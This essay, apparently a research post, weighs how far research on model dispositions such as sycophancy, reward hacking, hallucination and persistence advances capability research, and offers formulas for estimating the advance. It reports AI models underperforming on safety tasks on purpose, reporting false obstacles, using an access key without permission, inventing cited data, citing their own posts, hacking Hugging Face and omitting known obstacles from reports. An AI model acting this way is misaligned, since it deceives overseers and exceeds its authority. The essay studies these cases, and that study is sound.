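How much work inoculation prompting saves also depends on whether a developer can add the instruction to every example without sorting them first. The two groups got different results on this. When Wichers and colleagues mixed cheating solutions with an equal number of correct ones and added the instruction to all of them, every version of the instruction produced a model that solved more problems than the original. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of secure code with 6,000 of insecure code. A special marker in the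 prompt triggered the insecure answers. Telling the model that it was evil didn't help much, perhaps because this was true of only half the data. It worked much better to say that the model was evil only when the prompt contained an unusual marker, even without saying which one.

Adding the instruction to every training example can weaken traits that the developer wants. With GPT-4.1, the instruction about Spanish also made the model less likely to use capitals. In a later experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, all of the training answers were in capitals and half of them were malicious. Adding the instruction only to the malicious half suppressed malice as well as adding it to all of them, and preserved more of the capitals. When the wanted trait was citing sources instead, it made little difference which examples had the instruction.

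This weakness reduces the capability value more than the safety value, since the unwanted trait disappears either way. The developer can reduce the loss by sorting good examples from bad, but sorting is a large part of the work of filtering. Rough labels may be enough, and they take less work than corrections, so the developer would still save some effort.

Long training causes problems for both purposes. Anthropic found that more passes through the data sometimes weakened the effect, and Wichers and colleagues saw early signs of the same thing. They suspect that the instruction gradually loses its influence on the model. A company that wants to get as much skill as possible from its data may want to train for longer, which is when the bad habit is most likely to appear.

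The general idea wasn't new to capability researchers in 2025. Wichers and colleagues cite methods going back several years that train a model on good and bad examples with different labels, then use the good label when people ask it questions. Those methods need someone to label the examples, while inoculation needs only a description of the fault. This saves work, but it is a fairly small step from what developers could already do.

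A company might also use inoculation to remove traits that safety researchers want to keep. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one, and the student may pick up the teacher's caution as well as its skill. An instruction such as "You refuse anything risky" might let the student learn the skill without the refusals. None of the experiments described here tried this, but nothing in the method limits it to bad traits, and Tan and colleagues removed Spanish as easily as capitals.

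### Whether developers use it this way

At least one leading developer, Anthropic, has started to use inoculation prompting in training its models, according to a statement by MacDiarmid and colleagues that Dubiński and colleagues cite. The stated purpose is to limit the misalignment that follows reward hacking. This is a safety purpose, but doing so also makes Claude easier to sell.

There is no good public evidence that any company has used the method to avoid cleaning its data. This is not very reassuring, because a company could adopt the method by adding a sentence to its training prompts, and people outside the company would probably never know. Saving money was also part of the idea from the beginning, since Wichers and colleagues present the method as an option when better supervision is too expensive or impossible.

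## Traits that are partly a disposition and partly a capability

Inoculation prompting can weaken a habit but can't supply missing knowledge, so when a model leaves a user's false claim uncorrected, a developer needs to know whether the model couldn't correct it or could have but didn't. Many of the failures that worry safety researchers combine both causes.

### Separating "cannot" from "does not"

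Researchers can estimate each part by testing a model twice, once under ordinary conditions and once with the best elicitation they can manage:

does not = best score − default score

cannot = perfect score − best score.

Suppose a model reads 100 false claims and corrects 40 of them by default. When the researchers tell it to be critical, it corrects 75. Of the 60 claims it missed at first, 35 are due to disposition and 25 to a lack of capability. (These numbers are invented.)

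The researchers should compare the answers claim by claim as well as in total. If the model, when told to be critical, missed 5 of the 40 claims it originally corrected, then it corrected 80 different claims across the two tests. The split is therefore 40 claims it corrected only when told to be critical and 20 it corrected in neither test. The tests should also include some true claims, because a model told to be critical may start rejecting everything.

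*FIGS* (2026) tests sycophancy over several turns of conversation. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 64.4% of the time by default and 24.9% of the time with a prompt written to prevent sycophancy. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell from 27.4% to 8.2%. A stricter prompt that insisted on facts lowered Gemini's rate by another 17.5 points, so the model was capable of avoiding most of the remaining failures. But the stricter prompt also made Gemini much worse at offering users appropriate emotional support. The researchers had tuned the first prompt on the test's own scoring rules, so it might work less well elsewhere.

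The main weakness of the method is that poor elicitation makes a disposition look like a lack of skill. The obvious instruction is often not the best one. In *SWAY* (2026), telling models not to be sycophantic sometimes made a Llama model more sycophantic and made two Claude models disagree with users too much. Prompting the models to reason about the opposite assumption brought sycophancy close to zero in most cases. The UK government's AI Security Institute similarly found that asking a model to rephrase the user's statement as a question worked better than telling it not to be sycophantic. Tone can also matter. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed sycophantically 93% of the time under a casual framing, 5% under a neutral one and 2% under an expert one.

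Elicitation can also overestimate what a model could already do. If researchers fine-tune a model to get its best performance, they may teach it a new skill and then count that skill as one it already had.

In November 2026, OpenAI described a disposition that looked like a lack of skill. Its researchers had noticed that GPT-6 Astra was making poor progress on AI safety research. The model abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself, according to the OpenAI account that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation. Astra completed about 10% of the scoring items when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capability research.

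Anyone who saw only the first figure would have underestimated Astra's abilities. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the same research, adds that the gap shrank to 0.75 points when OpenAI excluded every run in which the model's written reasoning showed even brief ethical doubt. Telling the model to be careful, as a researcher might do in the hope of better work, widened the gap by half. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically hiding its abilities, and the simplest explanation is excessive caution. But Astra may have been holding back on the other tasks too, so the 6 points are a minimum.

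### Sycophancy

A model can become less likely to agree with false claims without becoming more likely to correct them. Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation prompting on problems that ask for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Most of the instructions that presented the user as correct reduced how often the model confirmed a user's wrong solution. But one instruction, which told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct, became much less effective when they replaced "behave" with "respond".

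*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) describes a stricter version of this experiment. The researchers rebuilt the test so that models couldn't pass it with a shortcut, and they counted correct answers as well as agreement. They tried 16 instructions in two positions, with four training runs for each combination. Instructions placed after the user's message reduced agreement the most, by 20.9 percentage points on average and by up to 55.3. But in every condition, the models rejected the false claim and gave the right answer less than 0.6% of the time.

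Instead, the models often refused the task, gave no usable answer or didn't commit to one. Some appeared to disagree with the user but kept the wrong answer. The paper calls this behavioral substitution. A developer who measured only agreement would think the training had removed much of the disposition, when it had partly replaced one bad behavior with another.

The models may have been able to do the arithmetic even though they rarely corrected users. Researchers could test this by giving each model the same problems without a user's solution. If a model solved 80% of them, its disposition would explain most of its evasive answers. If it solved only 1%, the training could hardly have made it correct users' mistakes.

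When a model does know the answer, its sycophancy can be fairly separate from its knowledge. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined questions that models answered correctly until a user suggested a wrong option. In an open Llama model, the user's opinion began to influence the result around layer 12, while the model retrieved its answer from layer 17 onwards. Disabling a small set of attention heads that carried the opinion removed most of the sycophancy and hardly affected accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. In two other models, more heads carried the user's opinion.

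However, users are sometimes right, and judging when to believe them takes skill. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained models to keep a correct answer when a user objected without giving evidence. On a set of fact-checking questions, this made Llama 3.1 8B more stubborn rather than better at judging objections. It gave way to unsupported objections 32.9 points less often than before, but when its first answer was wrong and it received evidence for the right one, it also corrected itself about 50 points less often.

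Training the same model on both kinds of example worked much better on those questions. The model gave way 26.4 points less often, and its use of evidence improved slightly. Joint training can therefore avoid the trade-off in some cases, but it failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern in leading models. Claude Opus 5 resisted users' suggestions far better than Claude Sonnet 5, but it was also less willing to learn from a source described as trustworthy. Such a source's suggestions were correct half the time, but Opus 5 accepted 27% of them, while Sonnet 5 accepted 98%. Models followed a user's false belief about as often when told that only a private grader would read their answers. This suggests that some sycophancy comes from giving the user's word too much weight as evidence, rather than from seeking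 approval.

A model can be good at a subject and still judge arguments about it poorly. The 2026 paper *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* found that how well models resisted wrong suggestions was only weakly related to their ordinary performance on the same problems. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best performers but did badly when a wrong suggestion came with a misleading justification written by another model.

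How much a finding about the origin of sycophancy would help capability researchers depends on which part of sycophancy it explains. They would gain little from learning that human raters prefer agreement. But *Not Just RLHF* reports that base models from four families gave way to pressure in the same way as the finished assistants, and that later training partly reduced the problem. If so, some sycophancy comes from how models generally learn to use information in a prompt. An explanation of how training determines the weight a model gives each source could help developers build better research agents, which have to decide which search results to trust.

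### Reward hacking

To cheat on a coding test, a model has to find a weakness in the test and then exploit it. Finding the weakness takes skill, while exploiting it without permission is a tendency:

P(cheats) = P(finds a loophole) × P(uses it once found).

Suppose one model finds 20% of the loopholes and uses half of those it finds, so it cheats on 10% of tasks. A stronger model finds 80% and uses a tenth of them, so it cheats on 8%. Their cheating rates are almost the same, but the second model is much better at finding loopholes and much less inclined to use them. Researchers could separate skill from inclination by asking each model to look for loopholes in the tests, as a security tester would, and comparing those it finds with those it uses when told to complete the task.

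Recent tests show that models vary widely in how often they cheat. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports tests by Gray Swan, an AI security company, in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate probably isn't due to a lack of skill. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's assessment that it and its smaller sibling are the company's most capable released models for cybersecurity, which involves finding weaknesses in software. But the same assessment found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor, so it might cheat more in ordinary use.

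Training a model not to cheat on tests can improve its real work even if its ability stays the same. A model might pass 90 of 100 programming tests, 60 by solving the problem and 30 by cheating. If its developer trained it to stop cheating, it might honestly attempt those 30 problems and solve 15. The number of tests it passes would fall from 90 to 75, but the number of working programs would rise from 60 to 75. The model hadn't solved those 15 problems before because it tended to cheat, and it still can't solve the other 15 because it lacks the ability.

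Something like this may be part of why the models that Wichers and colleagues inoculated and the model OpenAI trained on beneficial traits scored better on programming.

For a capability researcher, the most useful discovery about the origin of reward hacking would be which features of a training task let cheating earn reward. A method for finding and fixing faulty tasks would be a capability result no matter who developed it, because it would turn computation wasted on cheating into useful practice and give developers a more skilled model for the same money. An explanation of why a model that cheats on tests also starts lying in conversation would help much less with building skills, although it could make the resulting model safer to sell.

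### Calibrated uncertainty and hallucination

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it is 80% confident in are true. It can still hallucinate if it doesn't express its doubts.

A developer can investigate what a model knows about its own knowledge by asking it the same question several times. If the model firmly states seven different birth years for an obscure painter in ten attempts, the variation reveals uncertainty that it didn't express in any single answer. If it gives the same wrong year ten times, the developer has found no sign of doubt, and telling the model to be more open about its doubts might not help.

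The way developers score answers can produce the habit of hiding doubt. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect

p − k(1 − p)

points from answering, so answering pays when p is greater than k/(1 + k). If wrong answers cost nothing, guessing always pays. If they cost 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Changing the penalty changes when it pays to admit ignorance, without teaching the model a single new fact.

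The main failure in an incident that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 seems to have been that a model did not admit it lacked information. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a model that was answering routine questions about earnings in a California county. It failed to find the figures, even after using an access key without permission, so it invented some and attributed them to a legitimate source. The record of its failed searches was available to it, so it could have reported that it had found nothing without any unusual insight into its own knowledge.

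Saying "I'm not sure" more often isn't always an improvement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a user who asks how vaccines cause autism. Scientists have firmly rejected the link, so a reply that calls the science "complex and still debated" sounds modest but goes along with the user's false belief. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) lets models answer "uncertain" and records separately whether a user's false belief turns a correct answer into a wrong one or an uncertain one. Without separate records, a fix that reduced wrong answers only by making the model abandon things it knows could look like an improvement.

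Researchers can also look at the probabilities behind an answer. Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni's PARROT framework measures how a false claim from an apparent authority changes a model's confidence in both the right answer and the suggested one. Suppose the claim lowers one model's confidence in the right answer from 55% to 45%, and another's from 95% to 5%. Both may switch to the wrong answer, but the first started close to even odds, while the second had seemed able to answer correctly.

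Discovering how models learn to estimate whether their answers are right would help capability researchers. If a model solves a hard problem in two of ten attempts and can identify those two, a developer can keep them and discard the rest. The model could also use more computation on questions it is likely to get wrong. Discovering why models don't report their uncertainty would help capability researchers less, because developers can estimate a model's confidence from repeated answers or internal probabilities. It would mainly help companies sell models to people who need to know when to double-check an answer, such as doctors and lawyers.

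### Persistence on long tasks

An agent on a long task will meet missing files, broken tools and approaches that fail. It needs skill to get around these, but it also has to keep trying. Suppose a task has ten obstacles and the agent can get past any of them if it tries. If it has a 90% chance of trying at each obstacle, it finishes the task 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If that chance rises to 99% and its skill stays the same, it finishes 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰).

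Too much persistence causes a different failure. Engadget describes an OpenAI agent that had to list lakes above a certain size and give a web page as its source. It found the right lakes but couldn't supply the citation, so it posted its answer on the internet and cited that post. A less persistent agent would have handed over the list and admitted that it had no source.

OpenAI had to weigh greater persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions in September 2026, when it dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model was less lazy on difficult tasks, but it sometimes carried on without asking permission and didn't always accurately report what it had done.

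A more capable agent isn't always more likely to exceed its authority. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, but its next model, GPT-6 Astra, improved. OpenAI tested the models on hard or impossible tasks, based on an incident in which its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorized goal in 48% of cases and Astra in none. The improvement was smaller in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, where Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI attributes the progress to changes throughout training, from the pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. However, GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the problem can easily return.

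Honest reporting is a separate part of the trait. OpenAI's November 2026 assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted by thezvi, found that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work. They could presumably have mentioned these obstacles, so the omissions mainly reflect disposition rather than capability.

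Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes wording that OpenAI suggests developers use to tell an agent when to stop during long tasks. Under these instructions, the model should make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but stop if the scope of the task changes greatly and check with the user before doing anything irreversible. Following them requires skill as well as willingness, because an agent that doesn't realize a command will erase the only copy of a database won't know to ask.

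Any company that sells agents would want to know why models give up too early, and so would a capability researcher. Persistence can produce new skill during training. Reinforcement learning strengthens the methods that lead to success, so an agent that abandons every hard problem after ten minutes can't learn from a solution that takes an hour. If a safety researcher traced early quitting to a particular kind of reward, a developer could change the reward, get more successful attempts at hard problems and train a more capable model on them. Research on why agents overstep could also reveal how rewards affect persistence, because a reward that discourages giving up may also discourage stopping to ask. Research on why agents leave obstacles out of their reports would be much less likely to help developers in this way.

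### Where a boundary is possible

Reward hacking depends partly on capability, because only a fairly skilled model can do it well. But researchers can measure whether a model finds loopholes separately from whether it uses them, and they can change whether it uses them without making it worse at finding them. They can do much the same for hallucination by comparing the uncertainty in a model's repeated answers with what it tells the user. In both cases, adding a second test separates the disposition from the capability much more clearly than a single score does.

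Sycophancy can also be separated from capability when the model knows the answer and the user offers only an opinion. It can't be when the user or another source might be right, because how much weight the model gives their word is then both a disposition and a large part of reasoning well. Explaining how training gets this right requires explaining something about how models learn to use evidence.

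Persistence makes it impossible to cleanly separate research on dispositions from research on capabilities. Developers can prompt a finished model to be more persistent, which makes persistence look like an ordinary disposition. During training, though, how long a model keeps trying helps determine which skills it acquires, so a finding about what makes models persistent is also a finding about how to produce those skills. Researchers who want to avoid helping capability research could still study why agents conceal obstacles or ignore limits on their authority, but they would have to be much more careful with explanations of why agents keep trying.

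## Estimating how far a published finding advances capability research

A finding about persistence may belong to both kinds of research and still save capability researchers only an hour. Anyone deciding whether to publish it needs to know roughly how much it would help them. Nobody can calculate this precisely, but a simple formula gives an upper limit and shows which facts would change the estimate most.

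### From a gain in efficiency to days of progress

The compute-equivalent gain, g, is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from a method. Suppose a model scores 60% on a test, and doubling its training compute would raise the score to 64%. A new method raises it to 62% with no extra compute. If score gains are proportional to the number of doublings, the method is worth half a doubling, so g = √2 ≈ 1.41, and the two-point gain is equivalent to about 41% more training compute.

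Developers find better methods all the time. If their algorithms become G times as efficient each year, they improve by a factor of Gᵗ in t years. They would match the new method's gain when Gᵗ = g, which happens after

days of progress = 365 × ln(g)/ln(G).

With G = 6, a 5% gain (g = 1.05) is worth about 10 days and a 50% gain about 83 days. These are upper bounds, because they assume that the developer didn't already know the finding, adopts it at once and would never have discovered it independently. They also ignore growth in computing power, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts at about fivefold a year for the largest training runs. If that growth continues alongside better algorithms, G becomes 6 × 5 = 30, and a 5% gain is worth only about 5 days.

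The figure of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. To find out what compute contributes, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which used one training recipe at several sizes. Capability rose by about 0.168 units whenever the natural logarithm of compute rose by 1. Leading models also improved by about 0.297 units a year beyond what their extra compute explained, so

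G = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The three Llama generations gave very different results, and the full range for G runs from 1 to 50. Other methods widen the disagreement. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got about 2.5, giving the most weight to the compute needed to run a model rather than train it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) also counts post-training and puts the rate at 16 to 60. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong copy objected that this result depends mostly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers probably used a lot of compute to make up for poor algorithms.

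| Estimate | G | Value of a 5% gain | Value of a 50% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 19 days | 161 days |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 | 10 days | 83 days |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9 | 8 days | 67 days |
| MIRI, low | 16 | 6 days | 53 days |
| MIRI, high | 60 | 4 days | 36 days |

Faster progress makes a finding worth fewer days, because developers would have made an equal gain sooner without it.

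### What developers already know or would soon discover

Three discounts turn the upper limit into an estimate:

expected advance = days of progress × n × a × s.

Here n is the chance that developers don't already know the finding, a is the share of them who adopt it, and s is the chance that nobody would have rediscovered it in time to matter.

Outsiders can rarely judge how widely AI developers already know a finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this partly because the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". At least one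 developer therefore thinks it knows valuable things that its rivals don't, and a safety researcher outside the company can't check whether a new result is one of them.

Publishing a method speeds up capability research mainly until the date when capability researchers would have found it themselves. Suppose a safety researcher publishes a method that saves developers 10 days, and capability researchers would have found it six months later. Models that developers finish during those six months can arrive up to 10 days early. A model due in the second year arrives on almost the same date as it would have without the publication, because developers would have had the method by then anyway. Any remaining gain comes from having slightly better models to help with research during the six months.

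If m is the number of months until some worrying capability would appear, and h is the time in which a finding has an even chance of rediscovery, then roughly

s = (1/2)^(m/h).

For a capability one year away, s is only 6% if h is three months, but 71% if h is two years.

The little evidence about h points to months rather than years. Two groups developed inoculation prompting separately and published it in the same month. Ho and colleagues estimate that the leading laboratories are probably only a few months apart in capability, which would be surprising if each depended on discoveries that the others couldn't make. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6–7 months behind American ones and would be 13–14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. Following that work in every way, including training on American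 models' outputs, copying proven methods, espionage and reading blog posts, therefore saves them about seven months. Published findings about dispositions can account for only a small part of that.

The number of people searching also matters. Tadepalli cites estimates that the leading laboratories' research staff has been growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year, and AI agents add to the search. But more searchers help less if they all look in the same places. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents choose training datasets for small models. They measured the overlap between two runs as the number of datasets both had used divided by the number either had used. The overlap was 0.24 for two runs of the same agent and 0.07 for runs of different agents. If agents' research ideas follow the same pattern, a company would rediscover a finding sooner by using the agent that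 first made it.

### Three worked cases

The inputs below are invented, though each has reasons behind it. They are for a case where G is 6 and the capability of concern is a year away. Ranges are in brackets.

| | Description of a bad tendency | Cheap training fix | New training recipe for skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in efficiency | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 1% (0.5–3%) | 20% (5–50%) |
| Chance that developers don't know it (n) | 50% (30–80%) | 50% (20–80%) | 70% (50–90%) |
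| Share who adopt it (a) | 30% (10–60%) | 60% (30–90%) | 20% (2–80%) |
| Months to an even chance of rediscovery (h) | 12 (6–24) | 6 (2–24) | 12 (6–24) |
| **Expected advance** | 22 minutes (13 seconds to 17 hours) | 4 hours (1 minute to 3 days) | 2.6 days (36 minutes to 6 weeks) |

The first case could be a study finding that a model flatters people more when they write casually. A capability team might learn from it to vary the tone of its test questions, or might learn nothing. The size of the gain affects the estimate most, because the highest guess is 100 times the lowest, while no other input changes the estimate by more than a factor of six.

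The second case resembles inoculation prompting. Developers could adopt such a fix in an afternoon, but an idea that takes so little effort to try is also easy to find by chance. Changing h from 2 months to 24 raises the result by a factor of 45, while varying the gain across its range changes it by a factor of only six. For a fix like this, it is therefore most useful to find out whether other people are already close to it.

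The third case could be a method for making models combine facts more reliably, discovered during research on out-of-context reasoning. Many developers would want this, but methods that work in small models often fail in large ones or conflict with those a company already uses. Anywhere from 2% to 80% of developers could adopt it, and because that is a 40-fold range, the estimate depends most on adoption.

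The extremes require every input to be at its highest or lowest at once, so most real findings would fall well inside them. Using Tadepalli's figure for G would roughly double every result, but the uncertainty about the finding itself matters much more. By the central figures, one recipe advances capability research about as much as 170 descriptions of bad tendencies. A reviewer with limited time should therefore mostly look for recipes in papers that seem to be about something else.

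### Measuring the gain

To replace the guesses for g, experimenters could run the test proposed earlier, in which only some groups of AI agents receive the finding. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, did this with capability findings. They used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people cut the time from 45 minutes to less than 3. In each of 19 tasks, an agent started from one record-holding program and tried to match the next record. Some agents also received hints about what the next record-holder had changed, in the form of pseudocode, a description in words, a short paper or a combination of these. The score was

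speed-up recovered = (old record − agent's time) ÷ (old record − next record).

Without hints, none of the agents recovered more than 20% of the speed-up on average. With all three kinds of hint, the best agent recovered 46%. But agents using the model DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because they tried complicated changes and broke the program. How much a finding helps therefore depends on who receives it.

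Zhao and colleagues used models from early 2025, and today's models are far stronger. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) lists a later project in which the company Prime Intellect had agents run a large-scale search for speedrun improvements. Stronger agents can make better use of a hint, but they also discover more without one, so a published finding could become more or less useful to them.

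No one appears to have published a controlled test of this kind for a disposition finding. Zhao and colleagues' hints all described ways to train a model faster, so their results can't show how much an explanation of sycophancy would help the same agents.

Wang and colleagues set a good example for the experimental controls. They fixed the starting model, the tools and the training method, let agents change only the data and a few training settings, and scored the results on test questions the agents never saw. Their results also show how hard it would be to detect a small effect. The best agent improved the models by an average of 2.3 percentage points, but the gain varied from 0.2 to 4.3 points when the researchers kept the same underlying AI model and changed the software that ran it as an agent. With differences of that size, experimenters would need a very large number of trials to detect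 the effect of a finding worth 1% of training compute.

The measured gain also depends on the size of the models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison between the Transformer and the LSTM, an older network design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A test on small models could therefore badly underestimate g for some findings. For others, it could show a gain that disappears at full scale.

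Experimenters should also measure g on the finished model. A common measure of progress is pre-training loss, or how badly a base model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, and says laboratories rarely share their figures. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that when base models predict text equally well, the open models built on them have still improved 52% as fast as the best open models overall. Most disposition findings concern later training, so a test of pre-training loss alone would miss much of their effect.

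### Tracing adoption

Researchers could estimate how often capability research uses findings about dispositions by taking a few hundred papers about dispositions, finding the capability papers that cite them, and checking whether each one uses the earlier result or only mentions it. By this standard, "Hungry Hungry Hippos", which introduced the H3 architecture, counts as using the research on induction heads because it based its tests on that research. Researchers could also read the training code and technical reports released with open models.

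The spread of some ideas is easy to trace. Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a network's weights, came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, and Zhao and colleagues cite later work showing that it benefits much larger models. But companies that keep their methods secret can use a finding without citing it, so citation counts would miss some adoption. They would also overstate a paper's effect on capabilities whenever a company would soon have found the method without it.

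### The balance between safety and capability research

Chan and colleagues propose measurements that companies could use to see whether AI is speeding up capability research more than safety research:

- AI agents' scores on safety research tasks and on capability research tasks
- the results of AI agents, people and mixed teams on both kinds of task
- how much faster staff on safety and capability teams say AI makes them
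- the number and seniority of researchers on each team
- the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score.

Chan and colleagues consider the first and third the easiest to collect. One obstacle is that most existing tests of AI research ability cover software engineering, and few cover tasks specific to safety. They also suspect that safety research may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. An agent can quickly tell whether a program trains faster, but may not be able to tell whether a model has stopped deceiving people or only hides it better.

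Staff surveys are easy to run but unreliable. In May 2026, METR criticized a survey that Anthropic had used to judge the risk from automated research, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Staff impressions can also differ widely from results. In later figures reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), staff using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Delays elsewhere in the research could explain part of the difference, but a safety team's answer of "three times as fast" would still be hard to interpret.

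These measurements would help with the estimate only indirectly, because none of them isolates the effect of a single finding. They would supply a current value for G and show how quickly automated capability researchers might rediscover a finding. If agents were becoming much better at capability tasks, h would be getting shorter, and a safety team would speed up capability research less by publishing.

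### Combined gains and large numbers of findings

The formula adds up the days from separate findings, which is correct if their gains multiply. Two independent gains of 10% make training 21% more efficient, and the formula counts twice as many days for the pair as for one. But if two safety researchers each find a way to remove the same faulty training tasks, using both methods gains nothing over using one, and the total is too high. The total can also be too low. One finding might let developers train a model for longer without damaging it, and another might improve learning only late in a long run. The two could be valuable together even though each would look worthless when tested alone.

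These interactions matter more when AI produces findings in large numbers. A thousand easy fixes that each advanced capability research by about four hours would add up to roughly five months if none overlapped. But many would almost certainly repair the same few faults, and if nine in ten were duplicates, the total would fall to about 15 days. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, parallel researchers likewise duplicate some of each other's work, and new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

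That total could still be far too low if one of the thousand findings were worth much more than the rest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains in training efficiency to the change from LSTMs to Transformers, calculated on a logarithmic scale at the amounts of compute common in 2023. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. If disposition findings are similarly uneven, a single recipe that advanced capability research by six weeks would outweigh all the other fixes together.

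### Faster progress and extra revenue

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years covered as in the two years before. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this speedup. If algorithmic progress has sped up by the same factor, a 5% gain equals about 5 days of progress instead of 10.

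As capability research speeds up, the same finding advances it by fewer days. Whether this makes publishing less harmful depends on whether the harm is measured in lost preparation time or in added capability. A legislature that needs six months to pass a law loses fewer days to each finding. But each day now brings more progress, so the finding adds as much capability to the next model as it did before.

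Growth may also not be constant. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, progress in AI speeds up further progress enough to keep accelerating without more chips or people. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the data are too uncertain. If progress did accelerate this way, developers could use an early gain to do more research, and some of the advantage would remain after others had rediscovered the finding.

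The formula also leaves out revenue. If a fix only makes a model easier to sell, g is 1, and since ln(1) = 0, the estimated advance is zero days. But more revenue pays for more compute, as Todd (2026) points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* If a fix enabled developers to use 1% more training compute, the advance would be the same as from a 1% gain in efficiency, or about two days, before any discounts. For comparison, Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT was one to four weeks. A researcher whose method might remove the main obstacle to a product's release should therefore estimate the extra revenue separately.

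## Limiting AI research assistants to questions about dispositions

Automated researchers could produce findings much faster than anyone could estimate how much each one would increase capabilities. A simpler idea is to restrict their work in advance. A laboratory would let its AI agents study how tendencies form, such as why a model flatters people, but bar them from studying how skills form, such as how a model learns to use a search engine. If capability research slowed, the agents could then keep working on safety without undoing the slowdown.

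### Four places to set the limit

The limit could be applied to the research question. A reviewer, probably another AI model, would read each request and reject any about how to create a skill or teach it faster. This takes few resources and stops unwanted work before it starts, but the reviewer has to decide before anyone knows what the research will find.

A laboratory could give its agents only the data and models they need to study behaviour. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that, roughly, starts from one example of bad behaviour, writes many similar prompts and fine-tunes a finished model to respond better. On a published test of sycophancy, where lower is better, it cut a small model's score from 68% to 42%, while the model's MMLU-Pro score hardly changed. An agent with only these materials would struggle to study how models learn chemistry. But it would need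 capability tests to check that it hadn't damaged the model, and those tests would also show when it had made the model smarter. The laboratory could run the tests itself and tell the agent only whether the model had passed.

A cap on the compute used in each training run would stop agents from testing ideas at the scale of a commercial model, where capability teams most need evidence. It wouldn't stop discoveries that take little compute, such as inoculation prompting. A cap on total spending would also allow many small projects. Anthropic's study of weak supervision cost $18,000, and a budget of $1 billion would pay for more than 55,000 projects of that size.

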